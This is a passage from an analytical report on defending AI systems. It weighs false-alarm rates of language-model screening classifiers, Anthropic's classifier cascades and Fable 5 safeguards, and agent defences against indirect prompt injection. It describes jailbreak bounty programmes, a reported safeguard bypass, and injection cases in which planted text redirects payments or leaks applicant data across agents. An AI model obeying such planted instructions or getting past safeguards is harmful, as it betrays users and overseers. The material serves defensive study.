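Any rearrangement of the model's descriptions that keeps attacked photographs nearest to the right place would satisfy the ranking loss, even one that ruins what the model had learned about clean images. The anchor rules out most of these rearrangements. When Kira and colleagues removed it, no version met the 5-point limit, and the most robust one lost 11.1 points of clean accuracy. Doubling the anchor's weight reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 4.6 to 3.7 points but also lowered robust accuracy by 3 points.

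On the validation images, ARAFT raised average accuracy under the two attacks from zero to 47.3% for SuperVLAD and 55.3% for BoQ, while clean accuracy fell by 4.6 and 4.7 points. Plain adversarial training exceeded these scores only after losing 14.3 and 13.0 points of clean accuracy.

The limit held much less well on new data. Averaged over four test sets, ARAFT lost 12.3 points of clean accuracy on SuperVLAD and 13.6 on BoQ. The loss was only 1.6 and 2.5 points on Pitts30k, but more than 20 on SPED. Even on MSLS, which resembles the validation set, it was about 9.4 points. An allowance therefore limits the loss only on the images used to check it. Because the anchor needs no labels, Kira and colleagues suggest applying it during training to unlabelled images from the place where the system will run, but they have not tested this.

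ARAFT also trades protection against stronger attacks for clean accuracy. Compared with plain adversarial training, it keeps about 10 points more clean accuracy and is about as robust at an attack strength of 2/255. At 4/255, its robustness is 9.2 points lower on SuperVLAD and 5.6 points lower on BoQ.

Freezing most of the parameters is another way to try to preserve the original model. In short trials, Kira and colleagues froze four or eight blocks of the network, and robustness within the 5-point limit stayed close to zero. Wang, Ding and Wang had more success by training only the 5% or so of parameters with the largest gradients under attack. Their vision transformer reached 41.61% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 41.16% from training all parameters, but its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower. The anchor has the advantage of acting directly on the model's outputs, which can evidently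 change even when most parameters are frozen.

### The results side by side

The table groups results by dataset, budget and attack, because a difference between groups may come from the test alone. Networks and training data also differ within a group, so it is better to compare each result with the last column, which gives, where available, the clean and robust accuracy of plain adversarial training in the same set of experiments. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 budgets are 8/255 or very close to it.

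| Test | Method and model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Plain adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | TRADES, β = 1, WideResNet-34-10 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 87.30% / 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-step PGD | TRADES, β = 6, WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 87.30% / 47.04% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Robust Alignment (RAAT), ResNet-18 | 83.69% | 47.94% | 82.92% / 46.74% |
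| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | TCN at its strongest setting, ResNet-18 | 87.44% | 25.28% | 84.07% / 31.29% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Robust self-training, WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | – |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Generated images, WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44% | 67.31% | – |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack adapted to the mixture | Adaptive smoothing, two models | 95.23% | 68.06% | – |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack adapted to the mixture | MixedNUTS, two models | 95.19% | 69.71% | – |
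| CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Robust Alignment (RAAT), ResNet-18 | 58.53% | 25.65% | 56.56% / 25.02% |
| Place recognition, mean of four test sets, 2/255 | ARAFT, SuperVLAD | 71.9% | 46.1% | 61.7% / 46.4% |
| Place recognition, mean of four test sets, 2/255 | ARAFT, BoQ | 74.3% | 49.8% | 63.4% / 47.2% |
| Place recognition, mean of four test sets, 4/255 | ARAFT, SuperVLAD | 71.9% | 22.8% | 61.7% / 32.0% |
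| Place recognition, mean of four test sets, 4/255 | ARAFT, BoQ | 74.3% | 26.0% | 63.4% / 31.6% |

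## Screening classifiers for language models and their false alarms

Robust training affects the answer to every input. Developers of language models can instead leave the main model unchanged and add a screening classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and can block or reroute them. A request that passes the check gets the same answer as it would have without the classifier. In ordinary use, the drawbacks are some extra computation and the benign requests that the classifier flags by mistake. The share of benign requests flagged, called the false-positive rate, has to be very low because almost all traffic is benign.

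### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is an attack, and that a classifier catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.05% of benign requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags about 50 benign ones and catches 0.95 attacks on average. That makes about 53 false alarms for each attack caught, so only about 2% of flags are right. In general, with attack share ρ, detection rate d and false-positive rate q,

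share of flags that are right = ρd / (ρd + (1 − ρ)q)

The table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per attack caught, if 1 request in 100,000 is an attack | Flags that are right, 1 in 100,000 | Flags that are right, 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,263 | 0.02% | 1.9% |
| 0.38% | 400 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 0.9% | 49% |
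| 0.05% | 53 | 1.9% | 66% |

When attacks are this rare, catching more of them hardly raises the 1.9% in the bottom row. A classifier that caught every attack would raise it only to 2.0%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would nearly double it.

A filter can still be worth using when 98% of its flags are wrong. By the break-even formula, this filter does more good than harm if a successful attack is more than 53 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked request. That is probably true of attacks that obtain help with a biological weapon, but not of those that only obtain a rude poem.

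Because only a small share of flags come from attackers, a developer is limited in what it can reasonably do with one. Blocking a single answer is a mild response, but closing the account after every flag would punish about 50 ordinary users for each attacker caught. Repeated flags are better evidence of an attack. If flags are independent, a benign user who sends 100 requests has about a 5% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.1% chance of two or more, while an attacker who tries ten times would get nine or ten. But flags may well not be independent, because someone whose ordinary work resembles an attack will trigger the classifier repeatedly.

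### Detectors that use an account's history

Researchers who built detectors for adversarial images often tolerated many more false alarms. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) note in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that some of this research set the false-positive rate at about 5%. They aimed for 0.1% and added that a real service might need an even lower rate.

Chen and colleagues' detector looks for signs that a user is building an adversarial example. An attacker who sees only a model's labels usually has to send a long series of nearly identical images to learn which changes help. The detector stores each user's recent queries in compressed form and measures the average distance from each new image to the 50 most similar stored images. If that distance is below a threshold, it reports an attack. They chose the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10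 training images if they arrived in random order.

Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they set off many detections. One needed about 325,000 queries per image and set off 6,377 detections, and the other needed about 14,700 queries and set off 288. Both rates are about one detection every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum because the detector clears its store after each detection and then needs 50 more queries to compare. If the service cancels an account at every detection, the attacker has to open hundreds of accounts. Chen and colleagues also tried adaptive versions of the first attack that disguised the similarity between queries, but these still set off at least 100 detections on average.

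The 0.1% false-positive rate applies to a stream of unrelated photographs. It could be higher in a real service, because someone who uploads 60 frames of the same video might look much like an attacker. The detector also can't catch an attacker who prepares an image entirely on another model and submits it once.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published detailed measurements of its screening classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of what users may and may not ask for. For example, users may ask for an explanation of high-school chemistry but not for help purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample requests and answers for each rule, and further steps translate, rephrase and disguise them. The researchers train two classifiers on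 these samples. One checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the main model writes it and can stop the answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted topics essential for keeping false alarms down.

In an automated test, a model guarded by classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of types excluded from training, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

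Sharma and colleagues also report a much harder test, done on an earlier prototype. They invited 405 people to join a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a domain. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten target questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far more benign requests than the later version, so the evidence of resistance to determined attackers and the evidence of a low refusal rate come from different systems.

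### A cheap check for everyone and an expensive one for a few

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both the refusals and the computation. They first replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless without the question. This made the system harder to get past but increased the computation by about 50%.

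To bring the cost down, they used a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and an expensive one checks only what the cheap one finds suspicious. The production version works as follows:

1. As the main model writes its answer, a linear probe reads the model's internal activity at each token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds them up to get a score.
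2. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues without further checks.
3. If the score exceeds the threshold, a second classifier, built from a small Claude model, reads the whole exchange.
4. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the second classifier's score, and refuses if the total is too high.

Anthropic tested this cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. For every 100,000 requests, that would mean about 5,500 second checks and 50 refusals. Using the probe alone at the same threshold would have led to about 110 times as many refusals.

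The probe adds almost no computation because it reads values the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

The probe has to judge an answer before it is finished, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to distrust them. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by averaging the score over 16 tokens, which removes isolated spikes, and by weighting the training loss at each position t by

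w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σₛ exp(z_s / τ)

where z_t is the averaged score and τ is a constant, set to 1. If an exchange has three positions with scores of −4, −4 and 2, their weights are about 0.25%, 0.25% and 99.5%. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening then hardly counts. In a benign one, nearly all the penalty falls on the most suspicious position, which is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to cut off an answer.

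### Reading the results

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The computation column sets the older design, with its separate input and output classifiers, at 100.

| System | Relative computation | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses found by red teams | Finds per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 |
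| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The 3.5% is a share of the older classifiers' computation, not the main model's. If the older classifiers added the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues reported, the production cascade adds only about 0.8% to the main model's computation. This is a rough estimate, since the classifiers in the two papers were not identical.

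Cunningham and colleagues' production cascade refuses 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by their own version of the older design. They compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the fall look larger. The cascade refuses more requests than either of the intermediate systems. Its clearest advantage is that it uses little compute.

A "serious weakness" here is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted as usable if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The production cascade has the lowest discovery rate, but that rate is based on only one serious weakness. If the cascade were no better than the older design, the expected number in 198,000 queries would be 3.7, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.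 The comparison is also limited because the systems guarded different main models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards over time.

No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions under either cascade. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without a probe, although they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. A low discovery rate among participants therefore does not guarantee that a cascade will stop more capable attackers. Attacks that get past the classifiers do tend to reduce the model's ability. Two attacks on the older design lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

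Anthropic measured its own system throughout. The researchers, all Anthropic employees, chose the questions and used language models to grade the answers. The British and American government AI testing institutes also attacked versions of the system, but the figures in the table come from Anthropic's programme.

OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its low-compute first stage checks whether an exchange is about biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of misuse. Detecting a topic is simpler than detecting misuse, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology exchanges, such as a student's homework on cell division, to the second stage.

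### Claude Fable 5: choosing more false alarms

In June 2026, Anthropic accepted far more false alarms in order to release a more dangerous model. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, was its most capable generally available model and had classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Only selected partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

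Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to be frustrated.

A wide margin can cause many extra false alarms for each extra attack it catches. Suppose widening it raises detection from 95% to 99% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 1%. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, the classifier then flags 950 more benign requests per 100,000 and catches 0.04 more attacks, which is nearly 24,000 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught. Anthropic defends such a tradeoff by arguing that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than a refusal. Both points are reasonable, but they depend on estimates of harm that outsiders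 can't check.

In launch tests of Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers, outside testers in a reward programme spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

The share of sessions flagged can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests that the production cascade flagged, because a session counts as flagged even if only one of its requests was. If a typical session had 20 requests and flags fell independently, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. The session figure also includes requests that the classifiers were right to flag, and it predates several changes to them.

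### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also launched with a hidden safeguard against work on building frontier language models. The model still answered such requests, but Anthropic made it less effective at them without notifying the user. thezvi's newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

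After an outcry, Anthropic took two days or less to reverse its decision to hide the safeguard, and flagged requests of this kind now visibly fall back to an Opus model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits, so a visible one must be more robust and takes longer to build. A hidden one could be narrower and flag fewer benign requests.

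This argument has some merit, since every refusal gives an attacker information. But hiding the safeguard makes each false alarm much worse. A user who sees a refusal can rephrase the request or go to another model, whereas a user who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may rely on it. Developers also lose the complaints that would help them find their classifier's mistakes.

### Withdrawal and return

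Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls, not complaints about its safeguards. The controls applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and required Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from other companies, could do the same, and that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

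The model came back with an additional classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the classifier also flags more benign requests during ordinary coding and debugging. A developer under pressure from a government may well add a filter for each reported attack, and the false alarms add up.

Anthropic later made its biology classifier less restrictive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published by Anthropic on 7 August, acknowledges that almost all biology queries were blocked when the model launched. Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand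 symptoms and study biology, but queries on virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

Letting more harmful requests through could easily produce an 85% reduction, so the detection rate matters just as much. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content and on research that could be used for good or harm. If that is right, most of the original fallbacks in biology were avoidable. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the company's next version partly as a response to customers' feedback about safeguards.

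### How a low average can hide heavy blocking

False alarms don't affect all users equally. If toxicologists sent one request in 2,000, a classifier that refused all of their requests and nobody else's would have a refusal rate of 0.05%, the same as the production cascade. The launch figure for Fable 5 is high enough that this could happen to a larger group. If specialists accounted for 2% of sessions and all of those fell back, 3% of everyone else's sessions could also fall back and the average would still be below 5%.

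False alarms are likely to be somewhat concentrated among users who work on a dangerous subject, because a classifier for that subject makes most of its mistakes on harmless requests about it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 probably also affected a very small group of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, a safeguard that affected 0.03% of all requests would have affected 30% of theirs.

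In cybersecurity, the concentration is intentional. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should do with four kinds of request:

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to verify users |
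| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

Dual use means the same work can serve attackers and defenders. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, so the activities in the second row make up most of these testers' work. Anthropic describes such activities as part of security professionals' daily work.

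When a classifier blocks a penetration tester's benign request, the block is a false positive by the ordinary definition but correct by Anthropic's rules, under which the classifier is supposed to block such requests. A developer that measures errors against its own rules can therefore report a very low false-positive rate even when an entire profession loses access to the model.

Biologists had a similar problem. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, Anthropic promoted Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery, and AI researchers objected on learning that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would frustrate legitimate biology users. It wrote that even after the August update, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Many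 of the fallbacks that the update eliminated were on everyday health questions, so virologists may have noticed little of the 85% improvement.

Reports would be more informative if they gave the false-positive rate for each field, such as the share of benign toxicology requests that the classifier flags. The overall rate helps estimate the total number of false alarms, but a hospital or a security company needs the rate for its own kind of work.

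### Refusing, falling back and verifying users

The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. A refusal gives the user no answer, while fallback sends the request to a weaker model, so the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models. If the weaker model handled 80% of the wrongly flagged requests equally well and failed on the rest, wrongly sending it 5% of requests would harm users about as much as wrongly refusing 1%. A developer who uses fallback can therefore choose a more cautious classifier.

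Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5 automatically falls back to another model in the company's apps. Developers who build their own software on Fable 5 get a refusal and a reason by default, but can choose to have another model answer instead. The default matters because a program that doesn't expect a refusal may stop in the middle of a task.

Fallback is least useful to people who need precisely the abilities that the weaker model lacks.

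On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. It attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The gap is tiny across the whole benchmark, but the affected tasks could include every one that a particular specialist cares about.

Claude Opus 5, released in July, has a cascade much like the one Cunningham and colleagues describe, and falls back over cybersecurity less often than Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, its checks cover files, search results and connected tools as well as the request, so text the user didn't write can also trigger a fallback, and a security report in the user's folder might be enough.

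A virologist at a hospital and somebody planning an attack may send exactly the same request. No classifier can separate them from the text alone, but verified access provides the necessary information about the sender. Vetting also lowers the base rate of attacks. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, a classifier with 95% detection and a 0.05% false-positive rate produces 53 false alarms for each attack caught. If the rate among vetted users is one in 10 million, it produces more than 5,000, which makes the case for relaxing the filter much stronger.

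Anthropic has separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which vetted organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 and for fewer restrictions on some other models. It can lift safeguards selectively. Its original plan for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry classifiers but keep the cybersecurity ones.

OpenAI has taken a similar approach with a special access programme for life-science research. It acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Selected institutions with service agreements can get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, though OpenAI still blocks some content. Before granting access, it considers an institution's intended work and its biosafety and security controls.

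Both companies' programmes favour established organisations. A student, an independent security researcher or a small laboratory may have an equally good reason to ask but find it harder to qualify, and will still get the refusals or the weaker model. Vetting can also fail, for example if an attacker steals an approved user's account. Anthropic therefore still monitors vetted users, and by default it keeps their Mythos traffic for 30 days to look for misuse.

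## Protection outside the model, and how to decide for a deployment

A screening classifier stops only the attacks it recognises. Other measures make attacks harder to launch, shorten how long they work, or limit the harm successful attacks can do. In the break-even formula, they lower the attack share ρ or the cost ratio k without reducing the model's clean accuracy. Raff and colleagues advise most companies to try these measures before robust training, although they acknowledge that the measures can inconvenience users and create work for developers.

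### Making attacks harder and shorter-lived

The simplest measure is to restrict access, for example by requiring a credit card at sign-up or a cryptographic key with every request. The requirement has to be harder to bypass than the model. To prevent the Chinese tax fraud, Raff and colleagues would have required people to register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key, so a fake face alone would have been useless. Similarly, a system that recognises callers by voice could accept only phones registered in advance.

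A service can also return less information. Raff and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition service return only "match" or "no match". An attacker could use a numerical score to tell whether each change to the image was helping. Withholding the score slows attackers but does not reliably stop them, since some of the attacks that Chen and colleagues tested needed only the final label.

Hand-written rules can back up the model. A bank might have a person check every first payment above a certain amount to a new account, regardless of the model's output. Raff and colleagues argue that somebody writing such a rule can usually work out how an attacker would get round it, but Cylance's whitelist showed that people don't always do so.

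Regular retraining can limit how long an attack works. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days to build an attack on the current model. If the company replaces the model every 90 days, the attack is useful for at most 60 days. If the company replaces it every 45 days, the attack is useful for at most 15. This assumes the attack fails on the new model, which is uncertain because adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data. A company can check by saving the attacks it catches and running them against each new version.

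### What an audit can prove

Random audits don't stop attacks, but they show how much protection a system needs. If reviewers check n randomly chosen predictions and find no attack, the 95% upper limit on the attack share is roughly

ρ < 3 / n

With 3,000 checks the limit is 0.1%, and one attack found among them would raise it to about 0.16%.

If reviewers recognise only a fraction s of attacks, the limit becomes 3/(s · n). Reviewers who miss half of all attacks can then rule out only a share above 0.2%, and reviewers who miss nine in ten can rule out only a share above 1%. A deployer can estimate s by secretly adding known attacks to the sample. The audit has to continue after the decision because attackers can change their behaviour.

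### Where a robust model is still necessary

Raff and colleagues found two situations among their eight cases in which robust training is part of the solution. In the first, someone has stolen, or could have stolen, the model or its training data, as with the face-recognition company that left its data and code exposed. The thief can then develop a white-box attack on their own computer, where no query limits or account checks apply. The robust model is a second line of defence, and better ordinary security might have made it unnecessary.

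The second situation is software that attackers can reverse-engineer on their own machines, such as antivirus products. Here, a defence built for the task may have fewer drawbacks than general adversarial training. Raff and colleagues point to malware detectors by Fleshman and others, which use non-negative weights so that extra content can't make a file look safer. This prevents attackers from disguising malware by adding harmless-looking text, which is how outsiders got past Cylance.

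In the other six cases, Raff and colleagues think that measures outside the model could have been enough.

### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email or make payments. Conditions on access help less with agents, because the user may be honest while an attacker writes a web page or email that the agent will read. Text planted there to divert the agent from the user's task is an indirect prompt injection.

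Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a widely used test of agents under such attacks. Its 97 tasks involve office work, Slack messages, travel and banking. For example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the attacker has planted an instruction to send money elsewhere. A program checks afterwards what the agent actually did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge, because the injection might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

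- benign utility, the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack;
- utility under attack, the share of task–attack pairs in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- attack success rate, the share of pairs in which it does what the attacker wanted.

Benign utility corresponds to clean accuracy. The other two can add up to less than 100%, since an agent can fail at both tasks. *SecOPD* (2026), which uses a later version with 949 pairs, notes that they can also overlap. In its version of the measure, an agent that pays the user's bill and then sends money to the attacker counts as a success in both.

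*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the results of several simple defences from AgentDojo's published logs, for GPT-4o on 76 tasks:

| Defence | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 82.9% | 25.4% |
| Classifier that looks for injections | 42.1% | 7.9% |
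| Tool filter | 69.7% | 6.5% |

The classifier's false alarms reduce utility by 25 points. The tool filter has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, so an agent asked to summarise emails can't then send one. The filter stops slightly more attacks than the classifier without measurably reducing performance on ordinary tasks. But it fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need, or when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as it does in 17% of AgentDojo's original cases.

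### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and others introduced in 2025, goes further and separates the user's trusted instructions from everything the agent reads. Suppose that a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack:

1. A privileged model, which sees only the request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program that fetches the records, has them summarised and sends the result to Julie.
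2. An interpreter runs the program and fetches the records without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the records and writes the summary.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and checks any security policies before it lets a tool run.

If a record contains an instruction to email the list to an outsider, it may fool the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the program has no email step. The attacker may still be able to corrupt the summary. In the same way, a hotel's listing could cause the quarantined model to recommend that hotel.

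*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss in performance in systems where a main agent delegates work to specialised ones. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

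Most of the failures occurred because the privileged model has to write its plan before it sees any data. An ordinary agent can use another tool if it discovers halfway through that it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can take only the steps already in its program. It may also fail to notice that a tool has returned data for the wrong dates.

On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, average attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The few successful attacks all crossed from one agent to another. In one demonstration, the main agent put a summary containing an injection into its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't read. After the change, no attack succeeded,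 but performance on the maintenance tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

CaMeL's benefit depends heavily on the model. Without it, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL brought no measurable gain for GPT-5.5. The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger ones might still succeed against GPT-5.5.

### Attacks that adapt to the agent

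*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds, with only the number of successes as feedback. The table combines its results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on 57 AgentDojo tasks.

| Defence | Benign utility | Success of fixed attack | Success of adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 50.4% | 34.7% |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 33.3% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
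| Progent, which limits tool calls by policy | 57.9% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| ROPE, which traces sensitive values to the user | 59.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 28.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% or less |

The adapted attack does worse than the fixed one on the undefended agent because AutoDojo may not reuse its starting texts. On GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, AutoDojo raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28%.

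CaMeL is the most secure defence, but it also loses the most utility. Compared with no defence, it loses 35 points of utility and prevents about 50 points of successful attacks, so at k = 100 it breaks even when 0.7% of tasks are attacked. Compared with ROPE, which a deployer could choose instead, CaMeL loses about 32 points of utility and prevents only about 3 more points of successful attacks, which raises the break-even share to around 9%. The comparison with ROPE calls for some caution because several of the researchers behind AutoDojo also developed ROPE.

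Vague requests hurt both security and utility. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 43% of cases where the user specified everything, and in 88% of the 24 cases where the user left the action itself to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. CaMeL's planner can't write a program for a list it hasn't read, and an agent that does read the list has to follow instructions from a web page. A deployer can avoid some of this conflict by having the agent show the user the list and ask which items to carry out.

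Results also vary with the environment. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a command line, and neither clearly reduced attack success. Progent also cut utility by 64–75% of its original level on three of four models. One possible reason is that a single command-line tool can do almost anything, so limiting the choice of tools achieves little. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to the versions it tested. By contrast, *Twin Agent* (2026) reports that its own way of separating privileges allowed almost no successful attacks and gave slightly higher utility than the undefended agent. Outsiders would need to test it with adaptive attacks before a deployer could rely on those results.

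*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari and Acharya, 2026) gives a hint about ρ for agents that browse the web. It examined 1.2 billion web addresses and found injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one in 100,000. An agent that read 20 random pages per task would encounter injected instructions in about 0.02% of tasks. Using that share and the Gemini figures, ROPE is worthwhile if a successful attack does more than about 370 times as much harm as an unfinished task, and CaMeL is worthwhile if it does more than about 3,500 times as much. The true share of tasks with attacks could differ, because agents don't read random pages, some of the instructions come from site owners who mean no harm, and an attacker can email a chosen victim directly.

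### Two worked decisions

A deployer can use the same arithmetic to choose between a standard and a robust image model. For example, the standard model could have 96.0% clean accuracy but fail under every attack, while the robust one has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. These are CIFAR-10 figures from Bunzel, so the deployer would have to replace them with measurements on its own task.

A company uses the model to sort its internal photographs. Hardly anybody has a reason to attack it, so let ρ be 0.01%. A misfiled photograph does the same harm whatever the cause, so k = 1. A payment service uses the model to verify customers' faces. Let ρ be 0.5% here. If turning away an honest customer costs $1 and a fraudulent payment costs $500, then k = 500. The table gives rounded results for a million inputs, with costs in units of one clean error.

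| Use and model | Errors on clean inputs | Successful attacks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo sorter, standard | 40,000 | 100 | 40,100 |
| Photo sorter, robust | 64,000 | 25 | 64,000 |
| Face verification, standard | 39,800 | 5,000 | 2,539,800 |
| Face verification, robust | 63,700 | 1,235 | 681,200 |

The company should choose the standard model, because the robust one would prevent 75 successful attacks but misfile 24,000 more photographs. The payment service should choose the robust model, which cuts its losses from about $2.5 million to $0.7 million.

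When attacks are rare, the choice depends almost entirely on the product of k and ρ. The robust model is better if

k · ρ > 2.4 / 75.3 ≈ 0.032

The product is 0.0001 for the photo sorter and 2.5 for face verification. A tenfold error in either estimate would not change either decision. But if the payment service had overestimated both k and ρ tenfold, the standard model would be slightly better. The next table shows how large k has to be at other attack shares.

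| Attack share ρ | Robust model is better if k exceeds |
|---|---|
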